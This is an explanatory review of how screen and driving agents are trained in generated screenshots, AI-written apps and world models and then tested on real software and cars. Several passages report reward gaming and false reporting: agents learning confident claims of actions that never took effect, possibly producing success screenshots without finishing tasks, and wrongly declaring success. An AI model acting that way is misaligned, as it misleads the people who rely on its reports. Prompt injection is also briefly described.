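# Transferring agents trained in synthetic visual environments to computers, phones and cars

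## What a policy is and what changes when it leaves the synthetic world

Transfer from synthetic visual environments means training an AI agent on artificial images and then using it on a real computer, phone or car. A synthetic visual environment is any artificial source of images in which an agent trains or acts. The images may come from ordinary program code or from a generative model, which is a neural network that produces new pictures and video. Two kinds of agent are trained this way: computer-use agents and driving policies. A computer-use agent operates a desktop, browser or phone through its screen, as a person would, sometimes with typed commands as well. A driving policy steers a vehicle using images from its cameras. Both need more practice than they can get cheaply or safely on real devices, and both can fail when the real device looks or behaves differently from the one they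 trained on.

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a phone agent on imitation apps that run in a web browser, then tested it on a real Redmi handset. During training, payments moved no real money, and a single reset restored a damaged account. On the handset, the agent has to find familiar buttons in a slightly different layout and finish the task without accidentally messaging a real contact.

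*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering policy that the driver-assistance company comma.ai trained inside generated road video and released to its users. A real car responds to a steering command after a delay, wind pushes it sideways, and the driver in the next lane may react to what it does.

### States, images and actions

A policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent has seen so far into its next action. At step t the world is in some state s_t. For a phone, the state includes the files, the inner workings of each app and the balance on the bank's server. For a car it includes the position and speed of every road user, and the grip of the road. The agent never sees s_t. It receives an observation o_t, which here means one or more images, and takes an action a_t: a tap or a typed word on the phone,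 a desired curvature and acceleration in the car. The action helps to determine the next state s_{t+1}, which produces the next image o_{t+1}. If h_t stands for the history (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t) and g for the task, the policy is

π(a_t | h_t, g),

the probability of each possible action given that history and that task. The textbook name for this arrangement is a partially observable Markov decision process.

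The policy needs the history because one image leaves out too much. A single screenshot can fail to show scroll positions, stacked dialogs and half-finished text edits, according to *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which applies this notation to screens. A single road photograph does not show how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing. The comma.ai policy works from the last two seconds of video.

A rollout is one run of a policy in an environment, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next. Comparing a policy's steering with the human driver's on a recorded drive is an open-loop test, because the video stays the same whatever the policy does.

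A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what it has observed and the action it took. When engineers train or test another policy inside a world model, the world model serves as a learned simulator.

### Copying, practising and compounding error

The simplest way to train a policy is imitation. Engineers collect trajectories from people or from a stronger agent, then use supervised fine-tuning to train an existing model to copy the actions in them. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own attempts, and training makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. For screen tasks, a program or model called the verifier judges the outcome by deciding whether the agent completed the task.

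On-policy training means training a policy on situations that its own actions led to. Reinforcement learning often works this way, but on-policy training does not require a reward. In the comma.ai system, the policy steers a simulated car, and at each moment a second model supplies the action that would bring the car back to good driving. The policy learns to copy that action.

Copying recordings alone has a known weakness. Suppose that a copied policy errs with probability ε at each step, measured on the situations its teacher visited, and that each step of a T-step task costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (wrong). A mistake at step t may carry the policy somewhere that no recording covers. In the worst case it then goes wrong at every step that remains, so the expected damage can reach

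ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With a 1% error rate over 50 steps, an agent can take almost 13 wrong steps if one mistake leads to others, compared with an average of half a step if it doesn't. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the general result, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010: over T steps with error rate ε, the excess cost can grow as T²ε. Researchers call this compounding error. It can be far greater on a ten-minute drive, which takes 3,000 steps at five decisions a second, than on a phone task, which may take a few dozen.

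Goff and colleagues saw the effect in steering. They trained one policy only on recordings and another on-policy in generated video. The policy trained on recordings matched human trajectories on held-out video slightly better, but in closed-loop tests it settled properly into its lane in 5 of 24 cases, compared with all 24 for the on-policy version.

One standard remedy is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, engineers repeatedly run the learned policy, ask an expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data and retrain. Under the assumptions of the original analysis, the main term in the excess cost then grows as uTε, with ε now measured on situations that arise during those runs. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert then takes over.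 It is small when the agent opens the wrong menu, because the expert can press "back", but very large when the agent transfers money to the wrong bank account, and relabelling does not reduce it.

The T² bound also assumes that a learner can reproduce the expert's exact choice most of the time, which is plausible when actions come from a finite list but less so for steering, which takes continuous values. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, relative to its error on the demonstrations, even in systems that damp disturbances by themselves. The proof constructs hard cases, so it does not predict how any particular car will behave. The paper also shows ways to avoid this growth, such as policies that commit to several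 actions at a time or demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations. Still, the result is a reason to expect pure copying to be riskier for steering than for a screen agent that picks its taps and words as discrete tokens.

Imitation is also limited because an agent that copies only flawless runs doesn't learn how to recover when something goes wrong or when to stop, as *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out. Reinforcement learning can teach both, but it needs a great many graded attempts, and some popular algorithms compare several attempts from an identical starting state. Live services do not allow this. *Echoverse* notes that websites will not reset and that they throttle automated traffic, and *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that real phones involve logins and irreversible side effects. *World Models as an Intermediary between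 Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) warns that an agent practising on a live account could move somebody's money. A car learning by trial and error on public roads would make its mistakes in traffic.

### Four kinds of synthetic environment

Hand-programmed simulators are the oldest kind. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, moves vehicles with programmed physics and renders them from computer-aided design models. These simulators are interactive and have robust vehicle dynamics, but they don't look realistic, which both *REAP* (2026) and *DecoupleGS* (2026) attribute to handmade objects and materials.

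A reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. One common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits a cloud of small translucent blobs to the camera images, and a renderer can then draw the same street from a shifted viewpoint. Reconstructions keep the look of a real place, but they lose fidelity outside the corridor the vehicle recorded, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) adds that they reproduce natural pedestrian motion poorly. A recording also contains only one outcome. If the oncoming car slowed down, the data doesn't show what would have happened had it kept going.

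Applications written by AI are working imitations of real software. In Echoverse, the hidden state is the application's own database, so a click has lasting consequences, a reset is exact, and the verifier can check whether a booking exists. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) similarly imitates the mini-apps inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and then tests its agents on the real ones. Such applications preserve state and the consequences of actions, but they look somewhat less realistic than real software and lack any function their builders left out.

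Images generated step by step have no real application or street behind them. AutoGUIWorld has an image generator edit the current screenshot to show the result of a planned click, then edit that picture for the next click. This approach offers breadth, since the generator can depict software that nobody has installed, but it lacks a dependable hidden state. A document saved at step 3 may be missing at step 9, and a verifier has no database to check. The simulator's errors also build up, because each new frame depends on earlier generated ones. These errors are hard to trace. *Physical AI* explains that a fault in a hand-written engine usually leads back to a parameter or a missing mechanism, while a fault in a learned model is spread across its weights. The monograph also notes that a video model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to predict that actions succeed.

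Newer systems combine these kinds. In *Apollo World* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, one learned model moves the surrounding road users and another generates the camera and laser-scanner readings, guided by a reconstruction when one is available.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes how much the simulated and real environments differ from how much worse a given policy performs in the real one. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the drop in performance as G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π), where ψ_s and ψ_r are the same score measured in simulation and in reality. A bigger difference between the environments doesn't always cause a bigger drop. A phone agent may work just as well with the wrong wallpaper but fail its task because of a half-second delay. The simulation-to-reality gap is the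 set of differences that change how a policy behaves or scores. These are the differences that matter for training, so the simulator doesn't need to be a perfect copy of reality, which isn't achievable anyway.

The monograph *Physical AI* divides the gap into observation (appearance), dynamics, distribution (task mix) and objective (reward). Liu and colleagues, like *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), give actions a separate category and have none for task mix. They count delayed or imprecise execution as an action gap, while *Physical AI* places it under dynamics.

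Appearance covers what the images look like. Wu and colleagues report that their imitation apps differ from the originals in small layout details, animations and some icons, which could mislead an agent whose task depends on recognising one exact icon. A driving simulator that shifts recorded pixels to a new viewpoint moves surfaces correctly but doesn't correctly update how light falls on them. Goff and colleagues found that this caused visible lighting faults, for example in night scenes.

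Dynamics covers what happens after an action. A practice app typically responds at once, while a real service may time out or return half of its data, and an agent that has never met a failed request hasn't practised retrying. Similarly, a real car may respond late to steering. Goff and colleagues added varied delays, wind and other disturbances to their simulation for this reason.

Task mix is the range of tasks and starting situations. Liu and colleagues cite tests of the 2025 model GPT-5 in which its error rate on software tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English. In such cases the model often chose the right tool but filled in its fields in the wrong language. The cause is a mix of requests that training had neglected, though Liu and colleagues classify the problem under observation. A driving policy trained mostly on recordings of motorway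 cruising has the same trouble with an unprotected left turn across traffic.

The reward gap arises when the behaviour rewarded in training differs from the behaviour that works in the real world. Pandya and colleagues observe that on live websites, an AI judge's characteristic mistake is to accept an agent's confident report of an action that never took effect. An agent trained against such a judge learns to make confident reports. In driving, the reward that Baidu uses to train the simulated road users in Apollo World penalises collisions heavily, but it also penalises sideways distance from the recorded path. A driver who correctly swings wide around an opening car door would lose points for leaving that path.

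Engineers need to know which part of the gap they are dealing with, because each part needs a different fix. More varied colours in the training images, for example, will not correct a late steering response. A record of success or failure alone does not identify the part responsible; *Physical AI* recommends logging the commanded action, the executed action and the events that followed. Whatever its source, a gap makes errors compound, because a single misread image can lead the agent into unfamiliar situations where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

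### Screens and roads compared

Agents for computers and phones share training methods with agents for cars more than they share hazards. Prompt injection, for example, is mainly a hazard on screens. Someone places text or images in what an agent reads to make it follow someone other than its user.

| | Computer or phone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The screen often waits while the agent computes, though pages load late and pop-ups interrupt | The road does not wait, and a late action is a different action |
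| Reversibility of mistakes | "Back" or "undo" repairs many; a sent message or payment usually stays sent | Steering can correct a small drift; nothing undoes a collision |
| Ease of resetting | Instant in an imitation app, often impossible on a live account | Instant in simulation; on the road the same traffic never recurs |
| Hostile content | Any web page, email or advertisement may carry a prompt injection | Less routine; a tampered sign or road marking is the nearest equivalent |
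| Who can be hurt | The account's owner, and people whose data or money the agent can reach | Passengers, and bystanders who never agreed to take part |

### Early history

Both main ideas predate today's agents by most of a decade. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced domain randomization, which varies a simulator's appearance or behaviour during training so that the policy does not depend on any one version. They varied textures, lighting and camera positions in crude rendered scenes so that a network trained to locate objects would handle a real photograph as one more variation. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for a version of the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game, then transferred it successfully to the game itself. Some of their agents also learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing, but this did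 not work in the actual game.

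## Training screen agents on generated screenshots

An agent that learns by copying never touches the program behind a screenshot. *AutoGUIWorld*, from the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent, builds on this point. When an agent sees only screenshots, its training data depends on the software only through

P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t),

the probability of each possible next screenshot given the history and the latest action. A generator that gets this probability right can do without the file system, the application's code and the licence fee.

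To record real trajectories in a circuit-design package, engineers have to install and configure it, prepare files for each task and sometimes pay for the software. The Hunyuan training set covers 45 applications on Windows alone, and the team made it without running any of them.

The drawback of generating screenshots is that the environment has no dependable hidden state. The Hunyuan image generator receives only the current screenshot and a written instruction, so an off-screen change persists only if the instruction mentions it.

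### From an invented screen to a training example

The pipeline has six stages. It first samples a specification for a screen, which includes an operating system, a visual style and a set of open windows. For example, it might pick Ubuntu with a dark theme, and a LibreOffice spreadsheet called budget.ods in front of a file manager. A language model expands the specification into a detailed description, and an image generator, OpenAI's gpt-image-2, draws the screen from it.

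A language model then invents a task that fits the picture, here "Rename the Sheet1 tab to March and save the file". The picture comes first because a task written without it might refer to a file or window that the picture doesn't contain.

Next, a planner writes out every action in advance, along with the visible change that each one should cause.

| Step | Planned action | Change to draw |
|---|---|---|
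| 1 | Double-click the "Sheet1" tab | A rename dialog opens with "Sheet1" selected in its text field |
| 2 | Type "March" | "March" replaces "Sheet1" in the field; the tab itself still reads "Sheet1" |
| 3 | Click "OK" | The dialog closes and the tab reads "March" |
| 4 | Press Ctrl+S | The save icon loses its unsaved-changes mark; nothing else changes |

In the fourth stage, a model called Voyager uses the current screenshot to turn the planned change into a detailed instruction for the image generator. The generator edits the screenshot to match, and the edited version becomes the starting point for the next step. Because Voyager works from the generated screenshot, it can account for a dialog that appeared somewhere unexpected.

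A separate model, LocateAnything, provides the coordinates for each click. It finds the described target in the screenshot before the click, and the centre of that region becomes the label. Coordinates run from 0 to 999 in both directions, whatever the screen size. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, a click on a "Sheet1" tab centred on (95, 950) lands about 182 pixels across and 1,026 down.

Finally, Google's Gemini model checks whether each step's target is visible, the box around it is in the right place, the action makes sense on that screen, and the next picture shows the action's effect. The pipeline tried again to locate 3,390 targets that were visible but badly boxed, and it discarded steps it could not repair.

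Each surviving step becomes one training example. For step 3 above, the agent receives the task, the three screenshots so far and the responses for steps 1 and 2. It learns to produce a one-sentence description, such as "Click OK to apply the new name", and the click. This is supervised fine-tuning on scripted steps, and the agent never acts in the generated world.

### Results on real software

The Hunyuan team made 79,266 of these examples and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They then tested the model in live software, and each benchmark's own evaluator scored the software's final state.

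| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Ubuntu desktop) | 361 | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 154 | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| macOSWorld | 231 | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 143 | 14.0% | 32.2% |

On ScienceBoard, the model completed 46 tasks, up from 20. Of the 26 extra successes, 18 came from two programs, the graphing calculator KAlgebra and the molecule viewer ChimeraX. The model also became much better at finding things on screen, with accuracy rising from 31.7% to 57.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where each task is a single click on a dense professional interface. More accurate clicking may therefore account for a good part of the improvement on whole tasks.

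Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the message format rather than from the pictures, because the team tested the original model in the format that the fine-tuned model was trained on. The results also come from a single training run, though the average over the four benchmarks rose at all six checkpoints the team tested, so a lucky final score is less likely.

The team also trained the same Qwen model on about 350,000 examples from AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations on real desktops. The model trained on generated pictures beat the best AgentNet checkpoint on all four benchmarks, with the widest gap on ScienceBoard, 32.2% to 16.8%. However, the AgentNet model wrote out its reasoning before acting and the other did not. The team also did not equalise computation or the number of passes through the data. These differences may explain part of the gap, so the comparison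 doesn't show that a model learns more from a generated step than from a recorded one.

Although the agent improved on average, its performance fell in three of the 35 task categories, two of which involve the Chrome browser. Chrome scores dropped from 39.0% to 26.0% on OSWorld and from 11.2% to zero on Windows Agent Arena. These drops are surprising because Chrome supplied 44% of the training examples, more than any other environment, and *AutoGUIWorld* does not explain them.

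The third fall was in macOSWorld's safety category, from 20.7% to 17.2%, or from six successes to five in 29 tasks. A standard 95% confidence interval for five successes in 29 attempts runs from about 8% to 35%, which includes the earlier score. The result is therefore not evidence that training on generated pictures made the agent less safe, or that it left safety unchanged. All seven other macOSWorld categories improved, but there is no sign that this better general skill carried over to the safety tasks.

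### When the picture does not match the action

By one statistical measure, the generated screenshots resemble a real collection about as closely as real collections resemble each other. However, when Gemini checked 42,526 transitions on the three desktop systems, the next screenshot did not fit the action in 1,293 of them (3.04%). Some of those steps were faulty from the start, for example because the planner had chosen a button that wasn't there. After the team excluded such steps, 818 mismatches remained among 39,351 transitions (2.08%).

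The rate varied by kind of action, from 7.58% for dragging, 7.09% for scrolling and 6.35% for typing to 3.23% for keyboard shortcuts, 2.16% for single key presses and 0.67% for clicks. A click usually has one familiar effect, such as opening a menu, whereas typing has to reproduce an exact string. In the spreadsheet example, the generator might write "Match" instead of "March", or rename the tab at step 2, before anyone has clicked "OK". The audit found real errors of both kinds. The generator replaced terminal commands with different but plausible ones, and it turned newly typed text into a finished, styled flyer before the agent had formatted anything. In another case, a shortcut that should only have moved the cursor in Apple's code editor, Xcode, deleted and rearranged some of the code.

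The 2.08% figure covers mismatches that the pipeline finds and filters out, so the error rate of the finished training set depends on what Gemini missed, which *AutoGUIWorld* does not measure. The checker also compares only neighbouring pictures. If the tab went back to "Sheet1" six steps later, during an unrelated action, the checker might flag the odd change, but it has no record of the correct name. Removing a bad step also doesn't repair the ones after it, since their screenshots build on the faulty picture. If errors were independent, a mismatch rate of 2.08% would put at least one mismatch in about 22% of trajectories of 12 steps, roughly the average length for Ubuntu.

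The audit also doesn't report a measured mismatch rate for Chrome, which is the largest part of the training set and the part where real performance fell.

### Training an image editor on real screen changes

The Hunyuan team used a general-purpose image generator without fine-tuning it. *Imagine to Act* (Ning, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tuned FLUX.2-Klein, an open image editor, on recorded Android sessions. A vision-language model first described each pair of consecutive screenshots: what triggered the change, which elements appeared or disappeared, and what the next action would need. The editor then learned to produce the second screenshot from the first and the description.

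Fine-tuning improved the 9-billion-parameter editor, especially over several steps. A judging model gave it 71 out of 100 for single changes, up from 64 before fine-tuning, and 49 after ten successive edits, up from 30. The written description was essential. An editor that received only the action, such as "open this app", scored 22 for accuracy instead of 68.

Ning and colleagues argue that such an editor deserves the name "world model" because it works out layout without coordinates and leaves unaffected parts of the screen unchanged. But in their pipeline, as in the Hunyuan one, a language model predicts what a tap will do and the image model draws the result, so a better image model will make the language model's mistakes about the software look more convincing.

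The phone agents improved after training on single screenshots restyled with new colours or icons and on generated sequences of several steps. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in running Android apps, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 39.4% to 43.8%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% to 39.4%. The larger model's score on a second benchmark, MobileWorld, rose from 8.8% to 15.2%. Their training data included no real trajectories, but the restyled images and the first screen of each generated sequence came from real screenshots.

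A further experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model compares generated and real data more cleanly than the AgentNet one. The model scored 42.7% on AndroidWorld when trained on real recordings alone, slightly better than the 39.4% it scored with generated data alone. Adding imagined sequences to the recordings raised the score to 44.8%, adding restyled screenshots raised it to 47.4%, and adding both raised it to 48.3%. Restyling, the simpler technique, changes only the appearance of a real screen, but it helped more than imagined sequences did. The team trained each version only once, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

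Unlike the Hunyuan model, these agents became less accurate at clicking in a test on recorded screens. The 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on the harder version fell from 77.0% to 64.7%, with the biggest loss on small targets. The median distance between its click and the centre of the correct target roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.38 of the target's width. Differences in how the two pipelines label clicks may be part of the reason. The Hunyuan pipeline locates the target in the finished picture and then checks the box around it. In the phone pipeline, a planner proposes coordinates before the editor has drawn the screen, and the filter scores how clearly the picture supports the action. Ning and colleagues caution that their data does not isolate the cause.

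Long sequences were a problem for this pipeline too. In a set of 1,599 imagined trajectories, between 78% and 85% of the screenshots at each step passed the quality filter. Only 9.3% of the trajectories that reached step 10 had passed at every step, because a failure rate of about one in five compounds over ten steps. Long, intact examples are therefore scarce in the training data, and the surviving ones probably show easier tasks.

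That scarcity may explain why the agent trained on mixed data scored 10.5% on AndroidWorld's hardest tasks, while the one trained only on real recordings scored 13.2%. There are just 19 such tasks, so the difference is tiny. In its 17 failures, the mixed-data agent ran out of steps seven times and wrongly declared success six times.

### Drawing the screen continuously

The phone editor's 9-billion-parameter version takes 57 seconds to produce a screenshot. That is fast enough for preparing data in advance, but too slow for an agent that practises by acting and seeing what happens. *NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that runs at 18 frames a second and responds to each mouse movement, click and key press. One network keeps a running memory of the computer's state, and a second draws the next frame from that memory. The team trained them on 122,000 half-minute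 recordings of a simplified Ubuntu desktop with four applications, using about 23,000 hours of GPU time.

The simulator can also show software that was never on the machine. It was trained on desktop recordings with footage of the video game Doom spliced in, along with a fake icon and fake double-clicks, and it learned to launch the game, respond to the controls and close it.

A simulator used for practice must show the correct effect of each action it receives, an ability called action following. When trained only on recordings made by AI agents, this simulator learned that a window closes when the cursor moves towards the close button, even if nobody clicks. The team had to add random mouse and keyboard activity to break this false association. The finished simulator placed the cursor within about two pixels of the correct position but remained weak at detailed keyboard input.

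Human raters were only slightly better than chance at telling the simulator's output from a real desktop in clips of up to 20 seconds. Yet when the screen should have changed significantly, such as when an application opened, the simulator produced the right kind of change only 37.7% of the time. Some of the misses were probably correct changes at the wrong moment. Even so, the results suggest that a realistic appearance is not enough to show that a simulator is a good training environment.

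Rivard and colleagues also tested the simulator's memory directly by creating a folder, closing the file manager and reopening it after a delay of up to 256 frames, or about 17 seconds. The training examples for this task had delays of only 8 frames. The folder was still there in 52% to 62% of cases, and the simulator almost never invented a folder that nobody had created. This is impressive evidence that a neural network can carry memory well beyond its training, but a simulator that loses roughly four in ten new folders within seconds would be a frustrating computer to practice on. The team proposes the simulator as a safe place to train agents but did not train one in these experiments.

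*Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system with a similar profile, a video generator adapted to imitate desktops and text terminals. With explicit training on the cursor's appearance, the desktop version drew the cursor correctly 98.7% of the time. The terminal version got 54% of characters, 31% of whole lines and only 4% of simple arithmetic problems right. More detailed prompts raised the arithmetic score to 83%, but Zhuge and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model drawing answers or hints supplied in the prompts, not to calculation. They also fed the models logged actions in open-loop tests, so it is unknown how well the simulated computer would work when an agent chose the next click.

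### Stored state, permissions and proof of success

In the spreadsheet example, the last screenshot shows a saved file, but no file exists. If the agent had to reopen budget.ods in a later task, the generator could draw the "March" tab correctly only from a written reminder or by luck. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for screen simulators, tests whether one consistent hidden state could have produced all the screens in a sequence. Checking each step separately is not enough, because every change may look reasonable even when the whole sequence is impossible.

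Permissions are missing for a related reason. A real operating system controls whether an app may read the contacts or write to a folder, and it may deny access or show a prompt. On a generated screen, the app has whatever access the plan assumes. The instruction attached to every Hunyuan edit also rules out adding permission prompts or pop-ups unless the action explicitly creates one, and the data contain almost no obstacles or failed endings. Ning and colleagues suspect that their agents mishandle permission dialogs on real phones for lack of practice, but their logs do not record when a dialog was on screen, so this remains a hypothesis.

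The Hunyuan prompts cover impossible requests, such as switching the image editor GIMP to a "Blue" theme that it doesn't have. In the real program, the agent would open the list of themes and find no such entry. An image generator might draw one, so the planner has to add a note telling it not to.

Without stored state, there is also no certain way to check whether an agent completed its task. A verifier can only inspect the last screenshot, which was generated to match a plan that assumed success. This is tolerable for imitation learning, where the agent copies actions supplied by the planner, but it is a serious weakness for reinforcement learning, because an agent rewarded for screenshots that show success could learn to produce them without completing the task.

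## Training screen agents in generated working applications

AI can also write a working program for an agent to practise in, with a database that supplies the stored state generated screenshots lack.

Echoverse, which Microsoft Research released in July 2026, trains agents in programs of this kind. Pandya and colleagues define an environment as

E = (S, A, T, O, D₀),

where S is the set of possible database contents, A the browser actions, T the application's own code for turning an action into a change of data, O the pages that display the data, and D₀ the starting database. Copying D₀ again resets the application exactly, and comparing D₀ with the database after the agent stops shows what the agent changed.

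### Building an application and its tasks

Ten of the Echoverse applications imitate whole classes of software, including email, banking, health records and code hosting. EchoStay, for example, is a lodging marketplace with 23 database tables and about 3,700 listings from a public collection of real rental advertisements.

Each application starts with a few hand-written scenarios. AI agents expand these into a specification, and then into claims that a program can check. For EchoStay, one claim might be that choosing three guests stores the number 3 in the booking record. Coding agents then write the database, the server and the web interface. Separate agents test each claim by operating the interface and reading the database, and others repair whatever fails. The application moves to the next stage once at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains.

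The pipeline next writes tasks about existing database entries, such as a booking for a particular flat, and uses a database query to determine the correct answer or change in advance. An agent with access to the source code then checks whether each task can be done through the interface. The simpler method of keeping only the tasks that a strong model can solve would tailor the tests to that model's strengths.

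OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted every task, and the verifier kept the successful runs as training examples. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, on the resulting 21,009 trajectories.

If the task is a question, the verifier compares the agent's answer with the stored one. If the task is to change something, it compares the change in the database with the required change. A language model makes these comparisons so that "$288" can match a stored $287.62. It is given only the outcome and the reference, so an agent can't pass by claiming a booking it never made. However, the verifier allows changes that the task didn't require. Pandya and colleagues give the harmless example of an agent that also stars an email, but under the same rule an agent could book the right flat, cancel another guest's stay and still pass.

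### Why the gain shrinks on live websites

The fine-tuned model improved far more in the synthetic applications than on live websites.

| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 synthetic test sets | 36.5% | 67.1% | 48% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 66.5% | 71.5% | 15% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 40.5% | 43.4% | 5% |

The much larger GPT-5.4 averaged 80.7% on the synthetic sets. Training also removed a smaller share of the failures on WebVoyager (last column of the table), so its higher starting score doesn't explain the smaller gain there.

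Pandya and colleagues blame a mismatch in coverage, since the live benchmarks mostly test agents on looking things up on public sites, while Echoverse mostly trains them to change records in applications that need a login. In support, they report that adding their code-hosting application to an earlier, smaller training mix raised the score on live GitHub tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%. The increase fits their explanation, but the evidence is slight because those percentages match 24 and 26 successes in 41 tasks.

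Familiarity probably matters too. Ten of the 14 synthetic sets test the model in the same applications where it trained, while a live site's layout and data are unfamiliar. Within Echoverse, the score on calendar controls rose from 60.0% to 87.2% for types used in training, but only from 34.0% to 52.0% for new types.

The live scores in the table come from a hosted browser service that avoids many of the blocks on automated visitors. From an ordinary data-centre browser, the model scored 50.9% on WebVoyager before training and 55.6% after. Switching to the hosted browser raised the score by about 16 points, three times as much as training did. Unlike the synthetic tests, the live benchmarks are scored by AI judges working from screenshots and text, so the synthetic and live gains aren't on quite the same scale.

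### Depth, single controls and variety

An agent may learn little from an application, even if it looks convincing. Pandya and colleagues call an application deep if it supports every workflow its tasks need, from start to finish, and each workflow makes a change precise enough to check. By this definition, a booking site where the agent can't set the number of guests is shallow, even if it has many pages.

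They tested the idea on two live sites, the recipe collection Allrecipes and the AI model library Hugging Face. One model trained on short, self-contained tasks in shallow imitations of the two sites. Another trained on deeper tasks, in which early steps limited what was possible later. On Allrecipes, the original model scored 80.0%, the shallow-trained model 75.0% and the deep-trained model 85.0%. On Hugging Face, the scores were 48.0%, 48.0% and 65.0%. The deep-trained model also got stuck less often, and the number of Hugging Face tasks that hit the step limit fell from 15 to 9 out of 37.

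Each site has only a few dozen tasks, so a five-point drop is about two tasks, which is weak evidence that shallow practice does harm. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face, about six tasks, is better evidence that depth helps. But the two training sets were only roughly the same size, and two sites are too few to show how much depth helps.

Some failures come from a single control that the agent can't operate. Echoverse has two further applications that target such controls, one for date pickers and one for nested search filters. The date-picker application has six types of calendar in 100 designs, and its hardest tasks ask for dates such as "the last Thursday of January 2026". The team trained separate models on these two applications alone.

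| Test | Original model | Trained on date pickers | Trained on filters | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers, familiar types | 60.0% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| Date pickers, new types | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Filters, familiar types | 76.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Filters, new types | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that the models learned a rule rather than a layout. But training on filters alone improved scores on new date pickers by 16.7 points, compared with 20.0 for training on date pickers. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a general skill that has little to do with dates, such as filling in web forms or knowing when to stop. The skill carried over to live sites. With the data-centre browser, the model trained on both controls scored 34.3% on Online-Mind2Web, up from 29.5%.

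As the training data grew from 6,400 to 20,000 trajectories across a fixed set of applications, the synthetic average kept rising slowly, but the WebVoyager score barely changed (54.8% to 55.6%) and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding more kinds of application, up to the full twelve, kept raising the WebVoyager score.

In *CUA-GYM*, by contrast, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) seem to have gained more from adding trajectories than from adding applications. A model fine-tuned on 3,000 trajectories did modestly better on desktop tasks when the trajectories came from 80 generated web applications instead of 10. Doubling the trajectories to 6,000 across the same 80 applications helped considerably more.

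The two results may differ because of the number of examples per application. Echoverse had over 500 trajectories per application when its live scores levelled off, while the 80-application models had between 38 and 75. If agents can learn only a limited amount from each application, Echoverse may have reached that limit while the other project was still far from it. The projects also used different tests, so this explanation is a guess.

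### Reinforcement learning with a database reward

A model doesn't learn to recover from mistakes by training on flawless examples. Adding GPT-5.4's failed runs wouldn't help much, because large models tend to make different mistakes from small ones. The Microsoft team therefore continued training with reinforcement learning in five of the applications.

They kept only tasks that the fine-tuned model solved in one, two or three of four trial attempts. The method compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns little when all of them succeed or all of them fail. During training the model made eight attempts at each task, and every turn in an attempt received the reward

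R = R_attempt + R_step.

R_attempt is the database verifier's result for the whole attempt. R_step is 1 if GPT-4.1 judges from screenshots that the action took effect and that the next turn built on it, and 0 otherwise. Training subtracts the average reward over all turns of all eight attempts from each turn's reward, and makes turns with above-average rewards more likely. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a useful click in a failed attempt gets the same reward as a pointless click in a successful one.

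The database gives little indication of whether a half-finished task is going well, so the team added the reward for individual steps. But this reward relies on an AI's judgment of a screenshot, which the database was supposed to replace. To limit the influence of these judgments, the team gives the last turn no step reward if the outcome is wrong and excludes step rewards from the test score.

After 50 reinforcement learning updates, the score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of 11 or 12 tasks. These tasks came from the same five applications as the training tasks, so they do not test transfer. The live-web results above are from the model before reinforcement learning.

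### Practice programs compared with real software

*GUI-GENESIS* builds one small web application per task. An agent attempts the task in a real WeChat mini-app, successfully or not. A coding model then uses screenshots from the attempt to write an imitation of the app with only the functions the task needs, along with code that calculates the reward.

The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 969 tasks, then had people score it on 149 different tasks in the real mini-apps.

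| Training | Score on real mini-apps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.91% | 55 |
| Real mini-apps, AI judge | 40.94% | 61 |
| Generated apps, AI judge | 41.61% | 62 |
| Generated apps, reward in code | 42.28% | 63 |

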